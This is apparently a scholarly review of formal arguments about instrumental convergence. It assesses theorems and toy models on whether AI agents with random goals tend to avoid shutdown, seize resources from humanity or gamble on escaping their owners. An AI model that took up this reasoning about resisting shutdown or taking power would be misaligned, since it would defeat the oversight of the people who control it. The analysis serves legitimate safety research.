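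Gallow finds goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. But Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

Gallow doubts that these biases make an AI catastrophe likely. An act can be more likely than its alternatives and still be very unlikely. If you ask people to pick a number between one and a billion, more of them will pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but you shouldn't expect anyone to pick 500,000,000. It is also unclear whether the biases favor getting rid of humans. A world without humans might be more predictable, but an attempt to get rid of them might not be, since the result would depend on how they responded. Getting rid of them might also leave Sia with fewer choices, because dealing with other agents creates decisions.

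Gallow uses Russian roulette to show that having more choices isn't the same as staying alive. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round that has a one in six chance of killing her. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, and all the others start with roulette. If she can play at most two rounds and her values are IID normal, a resolute Sia has about a 64% chance of playing at least one. The chance would be two thirds if the plans were equally likely to be best, but those that include roulette leave more to chance, which makes each of them slightly less likely to be best.

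The result depends on Sia's random desires being as likely to rank dying in the first round above surviving it as the reverse, and on the safe option keeping her alive but giving her nothing further to choose. The example shows that an agent can stay alive without having further choices. In ordinary life, though, people who decline to play Russian roulette usually have many choices left.

### Single plans and sets of plans

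In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter objects that Gallow's one-off decisions leave out the actions at issue. People gain resources or improve their technology to put themselves in a better position for later choices, and no choices follow a one-off decision. The commenter suggests a world described by 1,000 numbers, which an agent can change over a million steps. The agent can start by making small changes, or it can first improve its technology so that it can make bigger ones. The commenter expects that improving the technology early would be better for nearly all random goals.

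Gallow replies that the aim was to prove things about every decision, and that the simple cases come first because a resolute agent treats a whole sequence of choices as one choice among plans. Gallow sees two opposing biases in the commenter's example and doesn't know which would be stronger. More plans may begin by improving the technology, but those plans may also leave more to chance.

The commenter answers that Proposition 3 compares one particular plan with another, while the question is how the *best* plan begins. For example, the proposition implies that Sia is as likely to prefer a million small changes as one improvement followed by 999,999 bigger changes. Suppose there are 100 plans, each leading to a different world for certain, and 99 of them begin by improving the technology. With IID values, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans, but the best plan begins with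 the improvement for 99% of desires.

The objection seems right. Even odds between single plans don't count against the thesis of instrumental convergence, which Gallow calls "mostly false", because they are compatible with a large majority for a particular first step, as Gallow's own game with the prizes shows. Gallow's point about chance is still relevant, because the 99% assumes that every plan's result is certain.

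This also explains how Gallow and Tarsney can both be right. In Tarsney's triangle, a plan is a single point. If we tilt the triangle at random, and upward tilts are as likely as downward ones, each of two points is equally likely to be the higher one. But Tarsney compares regions of points, and an agent values a region by its highest point, so one region can still be more likely than another to have the higher value.

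They also differ on whether two options can lead to the same outcome. Tarsney's argument for survival relies on an agent that stays on being able to get the same lottery it would have got if switched off. In a grand world decision, no two acts can lead to the same world, so neither act's region can contain the other's. Only permuted inclusion, the comparison with a relabelled copy, can still apply, and it doesn't guarantee a majority on its own. The size of any majority then depends on how many worlds each act can lead to.

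That number depends on what the worlds include. In the game with ten prizes, they include only Sia's choices in the game and the prize she gets. Suppose they also include how she spends each day that remains after she takes a prize, with two options each day. Taking the first prize leaves nine days and therefore 512 possible histories, taking the second leaves 256, and so on down to one for the tenth. With IID values, Sia now takes the first prize under 512 out of 1,023 desires, so she no longer waits under most desires.

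## How the environment creates the asymmetry

In Gallow's game with ten prizes, Sia's desires are equally random no matter how detailed the worlds are, but the majority favoring one choice depends on how many worlds each choice leaves open. Whenever a distribution over goals treats all outcomes alike, any such majority must come from the environment in this way.

Suppose a robot stands between two one-way doors, each leading to three rooms, and it can stay in any room forever. The two sides are alike, so neither door is better for most goals. Then a builder bricks up two of the rooms on the left. The set of goals is the same, but assuming no ties, the right door is now better for three quarters of them, because three of the four remaining rooms are behind it.

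### Where an agent ends up

Turner and colleagues proved results of this kind for agents that maximize their average reward over an endless future. Rewards collected on the way to somewhere else don't affect that average, because they come from a finite number of steps. Only the agent's *long-run pattern* matters, which is the share of time it eventually spends in each state. In the eight-state example, staying at L1 is one long-run pattern and alternating between L1 and L2 is another.

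*Theorem 6.13* compares two sets of long-run patterns that the agent could bring about. It has two conditions:

- **Matching structure:** swapping some pairs of states turns every pattern in the smaller set into a pattern in the larger one.
- **Separate futures:** if a pattern outside the two sets is ever strictly best, it doesn't visit any state that the patterns in the two sets visit.

If both hold, then in every orbit (all the rearrangements of a reward function), at least as many reward functions favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

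Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state where the agent can stay forever. If the agent can also stay forever in at least one other state, then in every orbit at least as many reward functions favour ending up elsewhere as favour ending up in the first state.

The corollary applies to more than shutdown. It also implies that a robot in a room tends not to idle forever in any particular spot, such as the exact centre, though it may pass through all of them. Shutdown is different because designers often model it as a terminal state, so an agent that will end up elsewhere must never enter it.

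Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man. They keep the rules but ignore the usual score, so a reward function can give any value to any game state. A ghost is just to the left of the player. Going left ends the game in a terminal state that shows the final position, while the other directions lead to thousands of different long-run patterns. Most reward functions therefore favour not going left, although few of them resemble the real score.

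Most reward functions here favour avoiding immediate death, but this doesn't mean that most favour never dying. The terminal state shows the final position, so being caught later in another corner of the maze counts as a different outcome. A reward function that values that outcome most also favours avoiding the first ghost.

### Futures that overlap or don't match

Both conditions are needed. Take an environment with only the terminal state, L1 and L2, where the agent can stay at L1 but has to return there from L2. Suppose the three states have the values 10, 9 and 0 in some order. Staying in the terminal state is best for three of the six rearrangements, staying at L1 for two and alternating between L1 and L2 for one. Swapping the terminal state with L1 turns the first option into the second, so their structures match, but more rearrangements favour the terminal state. The theorem doesn't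 apply to this pair because alternating also visits L1. If we include alternating in the larger set with staying at L1, the theorem applies and the two sides tie at three rearrangements each.

Chance can prevent a match. Suppose going left leads to A for certain, while going right lets the agent aim for B or C, with a 10% chance of getting the other one. Swapping outcomes can't turn the certain result on the left into either gamble on the right. If the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0, going right is still better in four of the six ways to assign those values. If they are worth 10, 9.5 and 0, going right is better in only two, because an agent that values A at 9.5 would rather have it than a 90% chance of 10. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular chance events make their condition hard to satisfy.

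Overlapping futures also explain the environment in Turner and colleagues' appendix where most goals favour the direction that leads to less POWER (their measure of how well an agent can do from a state on average). Going north keeps three lasting states within reach, and going northeast keeps only two of the same three. For two thirds of goals, the best lasting state is one of those two, and going north first adds a step to reaching it. An agent that cared only about its long-run average reward would be indifferent to the extra step, but Turner and colleagues consider agents whose discount rate approaches 1, and for these goals such agents do better by going northeast.

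These problems disappear at a clean fork, where two actions lead to completely separate futures and one set of futures contains a copy of the other. Turner and colleagues think such forks are reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions. They also point out that many environments, such as a building with three similar rooms, are regular, which makes copies easier to find.

Even at a clean fork, the theorems count everything an optimal agent could reach, including options that a real agent would never find. There is a policy under which you buy the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say you have the power to win the lottery. In another example from the paper, going left leads to a choice between two final states, and going right leads to a choice among three. Two of the three on the right each require one particular action out of 10<sup>10<sup>10</sup></sup>. With IID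 rewards, right is best for 3/5 of goals. An agent that can't find those two actions can reach only one final state on the right, so it goes right for only 1/3 of goals.

### Taking resources from regions an agent doesn't care about

Avoiding shutdown isn't the same as gathering resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents with a discount rate near 1 will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and Thorstad objects that they give little argument for it. An earlier paper addresses resources directly. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, describe a universe with these rules:

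1. The universe is divided into finitely many regions. At each time step, the agent takes an action in every region, and a region's next state depends only on its present state and the action there.
2. The agent has a pool of resources, which it divides among the regions as it likes. Some actions require certain resources. Actions can use resources up or produce new ones, and the agent keeps whatever it doesn't allocate.
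3. The agent has a separate utility function for each region, which depends only on the region's final state. Its total utility is the sum.
4. The agent chooses a strategy with the highest total utility it can get.

Resources can include technology as well as matter and energy. For example, the agent's actions in a distant region might have no effect until it has the means to travel there. Regions affect each other only through the shared pool, so if the agent doesn't care about a region's state, it acts there only to get resources for use elsewhere.

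Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a strategy in one region a *cheap lunch* if every step returns all the resources it uses and at least one step produces more. (Their illustration, solar panels that eventually pay back the energy it took to make them, is a little looser than this definition.) They prove three theorems:

- **Theorem 1:** if the agent is indifferent to a region, and there is a cheap lunch there that fits with an optimal strategy elsewhere, then at least one optimal strategy takes resources from the region.
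- **Theorem 2:** if those resources also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal strategy takes resources from the region.
- **Theorem 3:** this is still true if the agent cares about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than the most that the region's state could matter to it.

The proofs are short, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares say the theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. In Theorem 2, an agent that is indifferent to a region loses nothing by acting there, so any gain elsewhere determines its choice. The asymmetry comes from the second rule, under which extra resources make new actions possible and never rule out old ones. This is not always true of people, since wealth can attract thieves.

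Their example is a universe of cells, each of which is 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and turns the cell into an X permanently. It can also spend one unit to change a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, but may care more about some regions than others. Suppose people live in a home region with four 1s, and a distant region has four 0s. The agent gets one point for each 1 in the distant region at the end:

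| Points for each 1 at home | Best strategy | Total | Best total if it does the opposite at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Burn all four cells at home | 4 | 2 |
| 0.4 | Burn all four cells at home | 4 | 3.6 |
| 0.6 | Leave home alone | 4.4 | 4 |

In the last column, the opposite of burning all four cells is leaving them untouched. An agent that leaves home untouched has to burn two distant cells to get enough energy to change the other two.

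Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that in this universe the agent never leaves the people's region alone, whatever its values. The last row is an exception, but only because that region is already exactly as the agent wants it. If people preferred a mixture of 0s and 1s, the agent would burn or change all the 0s there, except perhaps one.

The paper's result depends on the resources being worth more than what it takes to extract them, a condition Bensinger (2015) includes in a summary of the paper in *From the MIRI Blog*. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think an agent indifferent to people would find Earth's resources worth extracting. Each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and living matter holds about 100 million more. They add that richer sources elsewhere wouldn't protect Earth, because the agent could use both.

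This reply answers the claim that an indifferent agent would ignore Earth because space has more energy. But the model also leaves out some common drawbacks of gathering resources. The agent can act in every region at once, so working in one doesn't distract it from another. Delay doesn't matter to it either, because it only values final states, so the model doesn't fit an agent that wants to deliver milk as soon as possible. Resistance can also be a drawback. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that a machine not much more powerful than humanity as a whole may find trade the easiest way to get resources from people.

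The theorems don't establish how many goals meet their conditions. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, compares an agent that is indifferent to people with a coffee drinker who cares little about the welfare of the coffee beans they grind every morning. Such an agent unsurprisingly treats people badly, but the instrumental convergence thesis is supposed to cover a wide variety of agents, including ones that care about people. Thorstad also notes that designers could give the home region a large weight, and the agent would then bring resources into it.

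If goals are drawn at random, with IID uniform utilities for each region's states, the probability that an agent is exactly indifferent to any region is zero. The danger to people then comes mostly from agents that care about the home region but want it in a different state than people do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect this difference because human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's. Independence is built into a random draw, but the theorems don't address whether it holds for a system that people have designed.

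### Dreamland

Thorstad tests Turner and colleagues' approach by representing shutdown as *Dreamland*, a large network of states, instead of as a single state. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other in one step, but it can never leave. Each state corresponds to a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

Suppose a robot can end up in any of nine lasting states if it stays on, but only one if it lets someone switch it off. If the robot maximizes average reward and there are no ties, staying on is best for 90% of the rearrangements of any reward function. If a Dreamland of 91 states replaces the shutdown state, entering Dreamland is best for 91% of rearrangements and staying out is best for 9%. Thorstad makes this argument with Proposition 6.9, which covers agents that discount future rewards, but Theorem 6.13 leads to the same conclusion.

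Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with a dilemma:

- They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland. But then designers could solve the problem of shutdown avoidance by telling agents about Dreamland.
- They can say that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar Dreamland's states are and value them about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer, but argues that it gives up the kind of counting that was supposed to show that agents avoid shutdown.

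Turner considers a similar objection in the post *MDPs are not subjective*. A critic might say that Pac-Man being killed by the red ghost is really five googolplex different states that look the same to us. Turner once accepted that the theorems depend on subjective choices like this, but later rejected the idea because the states are whatever the agent's designers have set it up to take as input, such as game screens. If the input for this death is always the same, there is only one state. Turner accepts that if there really were five googolplex death states, and reward functions could distinguish them, optimal policies would tend to die immediately. By the same reasoning, most reward functions would favour entering a real Dreamland.

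Turner's answer stops critics from inventing states for a given agent. But it also means that designers could reverse the majority by changing the input, for example by showing the robot a different meaningless picture in each state of Dreamland. Hardly anyone would trust this as a safety measure, because we don't expect a robot's goals to be spread evenly over its inputs. We expect it to care less about the pictures than about its work.

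### Differences that agents care about

A natural reply to Dreamland is to treat states as distinct only if they differ in ways that agents plausibly care about. In the example, all 91 states of Dreamland then count as one, and 90% of goals again favour staying on.

The states don't have to be exactly equal in value for this to work. Suppose we draw a single value for Dreamland as a whole, uniformly between 0 and 1, and then add a bonus of at most 0.01 to each of its states. The other states get IID uniform values. At most 11% of goals now favour entering Dreamland, instead of 91%. But we have to apply the same rule to the states where the robot is on. If those nine states differ only in which corner the robot idles in, they may also be nearly equal in value:

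| Where the robot can end up | Share of goals that favour staying on |
|---|---|
| Nine unrelated states if on, one if off | 90% |
| Nine unrelated states if on, 91 unrelated states in Dreamland | 9% |
| Nine unrelated states if on, 91 nearly equal states in Dreamland | At least 89% |
| Nine nearly equal states if on, one if off | 50% to 51% |

The reply therefore supports the claim that most goals favor staying on only if the robot has more influence over the things its goal might be about when it is on than when it is off. This is plausible for goals about the outside world, since a running robot can build things, cure people or calculate digits, while a robot in Dreamland cannot. It is less plausible for goals about what goes on inside the robot, because that can vary widely in Dreamland too.

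Thorstad is right that this reply relies on a substantive assumption about what agents value. In an earlier paper, he says that once we discuss how agents evaluate states, we can no longer use most of Turner and colleagues' results. That goes too far if we can first sort the states into groups, since we can then use the theorems to compare the groups. But the majority then depends on how we sort the states as well as on the environment, and we can't tell from a map of the states the robot can reach which differences between them matter to its goals.

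## How many goals favour power, and how strongly

Suppose we have settled how to sort the states, and 90% of goals favour keeping a robot on. We still don't know what the robot would do to stay on. Depending on which of these goals it had, it might fight anyone who came near the switch, or it might prefer to stay on but not enough to cross the room.

The *prevalence* of a subgoal is the share of goals, under a given measure, that favour it at all. Its *strength* is how much an agent with a given goal should be willing to give up or risk for it. Most train passengers would accept a free upgrade to first class, but far fewer would pay $200 for one. Most of the theorems described so far are about prevalence.

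### Majorities and averages

Turner and colleagues remark that optimality probability measures something like a median, while POWER depends on a mean. If all goals are ranked by how much better one option serves them than another, the middle goal favours the same option as the majority, however much is at stake for the goals at either end. A mean takes those stakes into account, so a few goals with a lot at stake can outweigh many with little.

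In the environment where going north leads to more POWER but is optimal for only a third of goals, an agent with any of the other goals saves just one step by going northeast. For the third of goals where north is optimal, going north leads to a lasting state whose reward is higher than the best alternative's by 1/4 on average (if rewards are uniform between 0 and 1), and the agent gains that difference at every step from then on.

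POWER isn't a good measure of strength either, because an average over goals needs a common scale. Multiplying all of an agent's rewards by 100 changes none of its choices but gives its goal 100 times as much influence on the average. The largest risk an agent would take to achieve a subgoal doesn't have this problem, since it depends only on how the agent's own utilities compare with one another.

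Tarsney describes a choice of this kind. An agent can accept its present situation or try to reach a more powerful one, with a probability *p* of ending up with an outcome it likes less. Write *u*<sub>0</sub> for the value of its present situation, *u*<sub>1</sub> for the value of the more powerful one and *u*<sub>F</sub> for the value of failure. The agent should try if

*p* < (*u*<sub>1</sub> − *u*<sub>0</sub>)/(*u*<sub>1</sub> − *u*<sub>F</sub>)

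If the more powerful situation is better by interiority, meaning that it improves on the present one in every direction, then every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will try to reach it if *p* is small enough, though *p* may have to be very small. Suppose an agent now has a 1/3 chance of each of three outcomes, and more power would let it move 0.001 of probability from any outcome to any other. If we scale its utilities to run from 0 to 1, its present situation is worth at least 1/3, and the extra power adds 0.001. If failure means getting the worst outcome for certain, no agent would accept a risk of failure above 0.3%. In this example, the prevalence is 100% even though the strength is tiny for every goal.

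Some claims of convergence don't require a high prevalence. Gallow counts an act as convergent, in a weak sense, if Sia (the agent with random desires) has a better than 1/*n* chance of choosing it from *n* acts. In a choice among 100 acts, an act with a 2% chance of being chosen would count, even though Sia would choose a different act 98% of the time.

### A gamble for more options

A simple model shows how prevalence and strength can differ. A robot can accept a guaranteed outcome, A, or gamble. If the gamble succeeds, the robot can choose freely among *k* other outcomes. The gamble fails with probability *p*, and the robot then gets the worst possible outcome, with a utility of 0. For example, A might be continuing its assigned work, and failure might mean that its owners catch it trying to escape and dismantle it.

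Suppose first that the utilities of A and the *k* other outcomes are IID uniform between 0 and 1:

1. If the gamble succeeds, the robot picks the best of the *k* outcomes, which is worth *k*/(*k* + 1) on average.
2. The gamble is worth 1 − *p* times the utility of that best outcome, so the robot gambles if A is worth less than this.
3. The probability that a uniform draw is below a given number between 0 and 1 is the number itself. The share of goals that favour the gamble is therefore the average value of the gamble, (1 − *p*)*k*/(*k* + 1).

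If the gamble carries no risk, the share of goals that favour it is *k*/(*k* + 1). With nine other outcomes, that share is 90%. It falls to 81% if the risk of failure is 10%, and to 45%, no longer a majority, if the risk is 50%.

Now suppose that each outcome is worth either 1 or 0. In one version, outcomes are worth 1 with probability 0.9, so the robot is easy to please. In the other, they are worth 1 with probability 0.1, so it is hard to please. The table gives the share of goals that strictly favour the gamble when the risk of failure is 50%:

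| Utility of each outcome | *k* = 9 | *k* = 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 45% | 49.5% |
| 1 with probability 0.9, otherwise 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0 | 55% | 90% |

An easy-to-please robot gambles only if A is worth 0, which is true for 10% of goals. At least one other outcome is then almost certain to be worth 1. For a hard-to-please robot, A is worth 0 for 90% of goals, and there is a 61% chance that at least one of nine other outcomes is worth 1, so the robot gambles for 55% of goals. Another 10% of goals favour A, and the remaining 35% value every outcome at 0, so the robot is indifferent. With 99 other outcomes, at least one is almost certain to be worth 1, and the robot gambles for about 90% of goals.

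The shares in the last two rows are the same for any risk above 0 and below 100%. A robot that values A at 0 has nothing to lose, so it would gamble even if failure were 99% likely, while one that values A at 1 has nothing to gain and wouldn't accept even a one-in-a-million risk. So if robots are easy to please, only 10% of goals favour the gamble, but each of them favours it as strongly as possible.

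The measure matters more here than the number of options. Multiplying the options by 11 adds only 4.5 percentage points to the uniform share, and no number of options could raise it above 50%. When *k* is large, the robot will almost certainly find something close to the best possible outcome. The share then depends almost entirely on the proportion of goals that give A a value below 1 − *p*, which is half in the first row, a tenth in the second and nine tenths in the third. Extra options make a big difference only if the first nine often contain nothing good, as they do for a hard-to-please robot.

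The same thing happens with less extreme goals. Cubing uniformly distributed utilities makes most outcomes poor, and taking their cube roots makes most of them good. Neither change affects how any goal ranks the outcomes, so 90% of goals still favour a risk-free choice among nine. But if the risk is 50%, the share is 71% with cubes and 11% with cube roots. We can't predict this share from a result that uses only rankings.

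The model also assumes that failure is the worst outcome for every goal. This is natural for people, but a robot with random goals has no general reason to rank its own dismantling last. If the utility of failure is instead drawn uniformly, like the others, the share of goals that favour accepting a 50% risk of failure for a choice of nine outcomes rises from 45% to 70%.

### More resources than what?

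The robot in this model has only one alternative to gambling. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that whether an agent has reason to gather resources depends on what else it could do. Sharadin starts from the common view that you have an instrumental reason to do something if and only if it *promotes* one of your goals. For example, opening an umbrella promotes the goal of staying dry unless the umbrella is full of holes. On this view, Bostrom's argument requires that acting to acquire extreme levels of physical resources promotes almost any goal. Assessing that claim requires an account of what it means to promote a goal.

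The obvious account is that an act promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but we have to ask more likely than what. Sharadin considers three answers and gives a counterexample to each:

- *Than if the agent did nothing.* Suppose a job applicant will get the job only by doing nothing further. Doing nothing then promotes the goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does.
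- *Than if the agent didn't do this.* An applicant is sure to get the job by writing to either the head of department or the dean, and will write to one if not the other. Writing to the head guarantees the job but doesn't make it any more likely.
- *Than it was just before.* An academic who will probably publish regularly has a 91% chance of tenure. Publishing only now and then would lower this to 75%, so on this answer it works against tenure, even though someone who publishes nothing has almost no chance.

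Sharadin's solution is that an act promotes a goal only relative to some alternative act. Publishing now and then promotes getting tenure compared with publishing nothing, but not compared with publishing regularly.

The claim about resources therefore depends on which options are compared. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none plausibly promotes almost any goal. Sharadin doesn't find this alarming, because an agent will rarely have only those two options. For example, cooking and eating people would serve almost any goal a man called Brett might have better than cooking and eating poison, but this is no reason to avoid Brett. A reason to acquire extreme rather than moderate resources would be more dangerous, but many goals don't provide one. If Sharadin wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner store right now, a dollar is as good as a million. Sharadin also suggests that a basic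 income could ensure that agents never have to choose between extreme resources and none. The suggestion is meant to show how much the argument depends on circumstances, not to propose a policy.

The gamble model partly supports this. Suppose the robot can already choose freely among nine outcomes, and success would add 99 others. With uniform utilities, the share that gambles is (1 − *p*)<sup>9</sup> × 99/108, because all nine of its present options have to be worth less than the gamble:

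| Risk of failure | One certain outcome at present | Choice among nine at present |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 92% |
| 10% | 89% | 36% |
| 50% | 49.5% | 0.2% |

Moderate options barely reduce how many goals favour having more, but they greatly reduce the risks worth taking to get it. The effect is smaller for a hard-to-please robot. The share that gambles falls from 90% to 39%, and those that still gamble would accept almost any risk.

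Sharadin's demand doesn't refute the formal results, because an expected utility maximizer always compares one option with another. The gum example is also less clear than it looks, since having a million dollars might make success slightly more likely, for instance if the price had gone up or the agent had to pay someone to open the store. On Sharadin's account, any increase in probability, however small, counts as promotion, so having extreme rather than moderate resources might promote even this goal. The account determines whether an agent has a reason, but not how strong that reason is. Sharadin mostly sets strength aside, but suggests in a footnote that reasons to acquire extreme resources will usually be extremely weak.

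Another account defines promotion by *fit*: an act promotes a goal if it makes the world more like the one the goal describes. If an agent's goal is to count every grain of sand, each grain it counts does this. Gaining resources doesn't, unless the goal is itself about resources, so Sharadin concludes that this account doesn't support the thesis either. But the account seems too narrow to be a fair test. Buying a train ticket promotes the goal of being at a wedding, even if having the ticket while you're still at home makes the world no more like the one you want. Sharadin notes that defenders of fit usually also count raising the probability of success as promotion, which brings back the question of what to compare that probability with.

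Bostrom's examples are mostly *open-ended* goals, such as calculating the digits of pi, for which more resources always seem to help. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most goals are open-ended. Extreme resources are also usually harder to get than moderate ones, and trying to get them can fail in worse ways.

How much the second reply matters depends on how quickly the value of success grows. Suppose a robot always prefers more digits, and can either calculate a million for certain or try for a trillion and end up with just one if it fails. If every digit is worth the same to it, it will try even if the chance of failure is 99.999%. If each tenfold increase adds the same value, a trillion digits are worth only twice as much as a million, and it will try only if the chance of failure is below 50%.

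### How much pursuit a catastrophe requires

Thorstad argues that the case for existential risk from power-seeking AI needs a claim about degree, which Thorstad calls *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*. The claim is that there are several things a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue to such a degree that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose power.

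This is much stronger than the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue power or resources at all. Most people want to earn money, far fewer would seriously harm others to get it, and very few try to rule the world. Thorstad thinks the last group is small partly because most people find world domination unappealing, not only because they expect to fail.

Theorems about avoiding shutdown don't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit either. As Thorstad points out, they are more useful for answering a later objection. Someone could accept that an AI system might pursue goals that would disempower humanity, but object that we would just switch it off. The theorems give a reason to expect the system to resist. They don't show that it would have such goals in the first place, because a system can avoid shutdown without disempowering humanity. A robot might simply hide, for example.

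Some writers try to reach the stronger claim by arguing that AI systems will be *misaligned*, meaning that they will have goals that people wouldn't want them to have. Thorstad replies that misalignment can be slight. A system that places a little too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned, but that is no reason to expect a catastrophe. Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment that would be serious enough:

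- *Catastrophic underweighting*: the system cares much less than it should about some ways in which humanity could lose power.
- *Rapid swamping*: the system values some other goal so much that a level of success it could really achieve would outweigh the harm of disempowering people.

The two robots that calculate digits of pi illustrate swamping. Suppose each would lose 100 points if it disempowered humanity. If the first robot gets a point for every million digits, 100 million digits are enough to cancel the loss. If the second gets a point for each tenfold increase in digits, it would need 10<sup>100</sup> digits, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Both robots have the same open-ended goal and the same concern for people, but only in the first could the goal realistically swamp the concern.

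Thorstad is right that a high prevalence doesn't establish this degree of pursuit. But an argument for serious risk may not need a wide range of agents to go that far. Thorstad takes the main version of the argument from Joe Carlsmith, whose premise is only that *some* misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways. A small share of goals with extreme strength could be enough, as in the second row of the gamble table, where 10% of goals make almost any risk worth taking. If ten systems had goals drawn independently from that distribution, there would be a 65% chance that at least one would gamble. (Systems from the same developer would probably have similar goals, so independence is a generous assumption.)

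Tarsney, responding partly to Gallow and to an earlier paper by Thorstad, makes a similar point about probabilities. A 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will have power-seeking tendencies would be more than enough to worry someone concerned about catastrophe, so it matters little whether the exact figure is above or below one half.

This is a good reply to anyone who would feel safe as long as fewer than half of goals favoured power. But it doesn't show that the chance is anywhere near 50%, and a tendency to seek power when doing so has no downside may disappear when it has one. Tarsney accepts this, and says the most interesting thing to calculate is how likely an agent would be to seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure would leave it much worse off.

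The gamble model allows a crude version of that calculation. Suppose success would give the robot a choice among 99 outcomes, but it has only a 1% chance of succeeding. About 1% of goals favour the gamble if utilities are uniform, 10% if the robot is easy to please and 90% if it is hard to please. All three measures treat the outcomes alike, so we can't use symmetry to choose between the figures. Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that the same problem affects any complete ranking of situations by power. A better calculation would have to justify its distribution of goals and, as Tarsney adds, its assumptions about the drawbacks and risks of seeking power over humanity.

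## Extending the theorems to trained agents

The theorems described so far apply to agents that always choose the best option by their own goals. AI systems are trained, however, and training may not produce the best behaviour for any goal. Two papers address this problem. One drops the assumption that agents choose optimally, and the other examines which goals an agent could have learned from its training.

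### Choosers that can be redirected

Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with *retargetability*, the ability to redirect a decision procedure's choice by changing a parameter. The parameter might be a utility function, a reward function used in training or any other setting. In their simplified Pac-Man game, going left leads to death, and going right leads to a cherry or an apple. A procedure is retargetable from death to survival if one fixed rearrangement of its parameter turns every value that makes death more likely than survival into one that makes survival more likely. A procedure that always goes left, whatever its parameter, isn't retargetable.

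The counting then works as it did for reward functions. If *n* different rearrangements each redirect the procedure from death to survival, and no two of them ever produce the same setting, then every orbit (all the rearrangements of one setting) contains at least *n* times as many settings that favour survival as favour death. The proof doesn't depend on how the procedure chooses.

For example, a player might choose each outcome with a probability proportional to e<sup>*u*/*T*</sup>, where *u* is the outcome's utility and *T* is a "temperature" that makes the choice more random as it rises. Economists and psychologists use rules like this for people who usually, but not always, pick what they prefer. If the three outcomes have the utilities 10, 5 and 0 in some order, these are the player's chances of survival:

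| Utility of death | *T* = 1 | *T* = 10 | *T* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7% | 49% | 58% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 69% | 67% |
| 0 | Nearly 100% | 81% | 75% |

Each row covers two of the six rearrangements. At the two lower temperatures, survival is more likely than death in four of the six, as it is for a perfect maximizer. At a temperature of 20, survival is more likely in all six.

Each column averages two thirds, as it would for any procedure that looks only at utilities, because each outcome has each utility equally often across the six rearrangements. The average is the same even for a player who always picks the worst outcome, or who ignores utilities and picks an outcome at random. So the two thirds comes from there being two ways to survive and one way to die, and it doesn't show that the player has any reason to survive. The procedure must still be able to bring about the outcome it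 picks. Turner and Tadepalli compare picking an outcome at random to driving to a randomly chosen destination, which is different from turning the steering wheel at random.

Ties also matter for a *satisficer*, which chooses at random among all outcomes that are good enough. If good enough means a utility of at least 3, a satisficer is certain to survive when death is worth 0. Otherwise death and one other outcome are both good enough, so it survives half the time. Turner and Tadepalli say that two thirds of the rearrangements favour survival in this case too, but by their own figures only a third do, and the rest are ties. The theorem still holds because no rearrangement favours death.

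The parameter doesn't have to be a goal. In another of their examples, a procedure reads a number from 1 to 6 and lets Pac-Man die only if the number is 1. He survives for the other five numbers, but a programmer could just as easily have written the procedure so that he dies for five of the six.

The theorem also requires that each rearranged setting be among those under consideration. For example, if we consider only rewards that give points for a clean floor and clean windows, the cleaning robot isn't retargetable away from the clean room.

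### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli apply their theory to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects items. Their analysis is theoretical and partly informal, and they didn't train agents to test it.

Suppose the player's five possible starting actions are up, down, left, right and jump, and every action except down leads to death. If the parameter gives a value to each *action*, down has the highest value in only a fifth of rearrangements, so a maximizer dies in most of them. If the parameter gives a value to each *final outcome*, going down is best under most rearrangements, because the player can reach far more outcomes by staying alive. Whether a maximizer dies or survives under most rearrangements therefore depends on what the parameter assigns values to.

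They next consider the screen after 1,000 steps. Many more screens are possible if the player has left the first room, since the player can then have different items, points and surroundings. If a reward function gives each screen its own value, and the agent reaches the screen with the highest value, most ways of rearranging the values among the screens make the agent leave the room. The ratio of rearrangements that favour leaving to those that favour staying is at least the number of possible screens outside the room divided by the number inside, rounded down.

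"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" also considers agents trained to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge by *reinforcement learning*, which makes actions more likely if they lead to reward. Nobody would choose a separate value for every screen, so the paper looks at rewards that give a fixed number of points for each key, sword, torch or amulet. No choice of points can retarget DQN, a well-known algorithm from 2015, to leave the first room, because it can't learn to do so. A better algorithm might explore three more rooms and find a sword. The paper argues that if an agent trained by this algorithm stays in the first room, which contains a key, then a key must be worth more points than a sword, and swapping the two values would make the agent leave to get the sword.

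This argument assumes that every item is worth a positive number of points. Since the player can carry the key and the sword together, a perfect maximizer would then leave to fetch the sword no matter which item was worth more. If the sword were equally likely to be worth positive or negative points, it would be worth fetching in only half of the settings. So this majority comes more from the choice of rewards than from the number of rearrangements.

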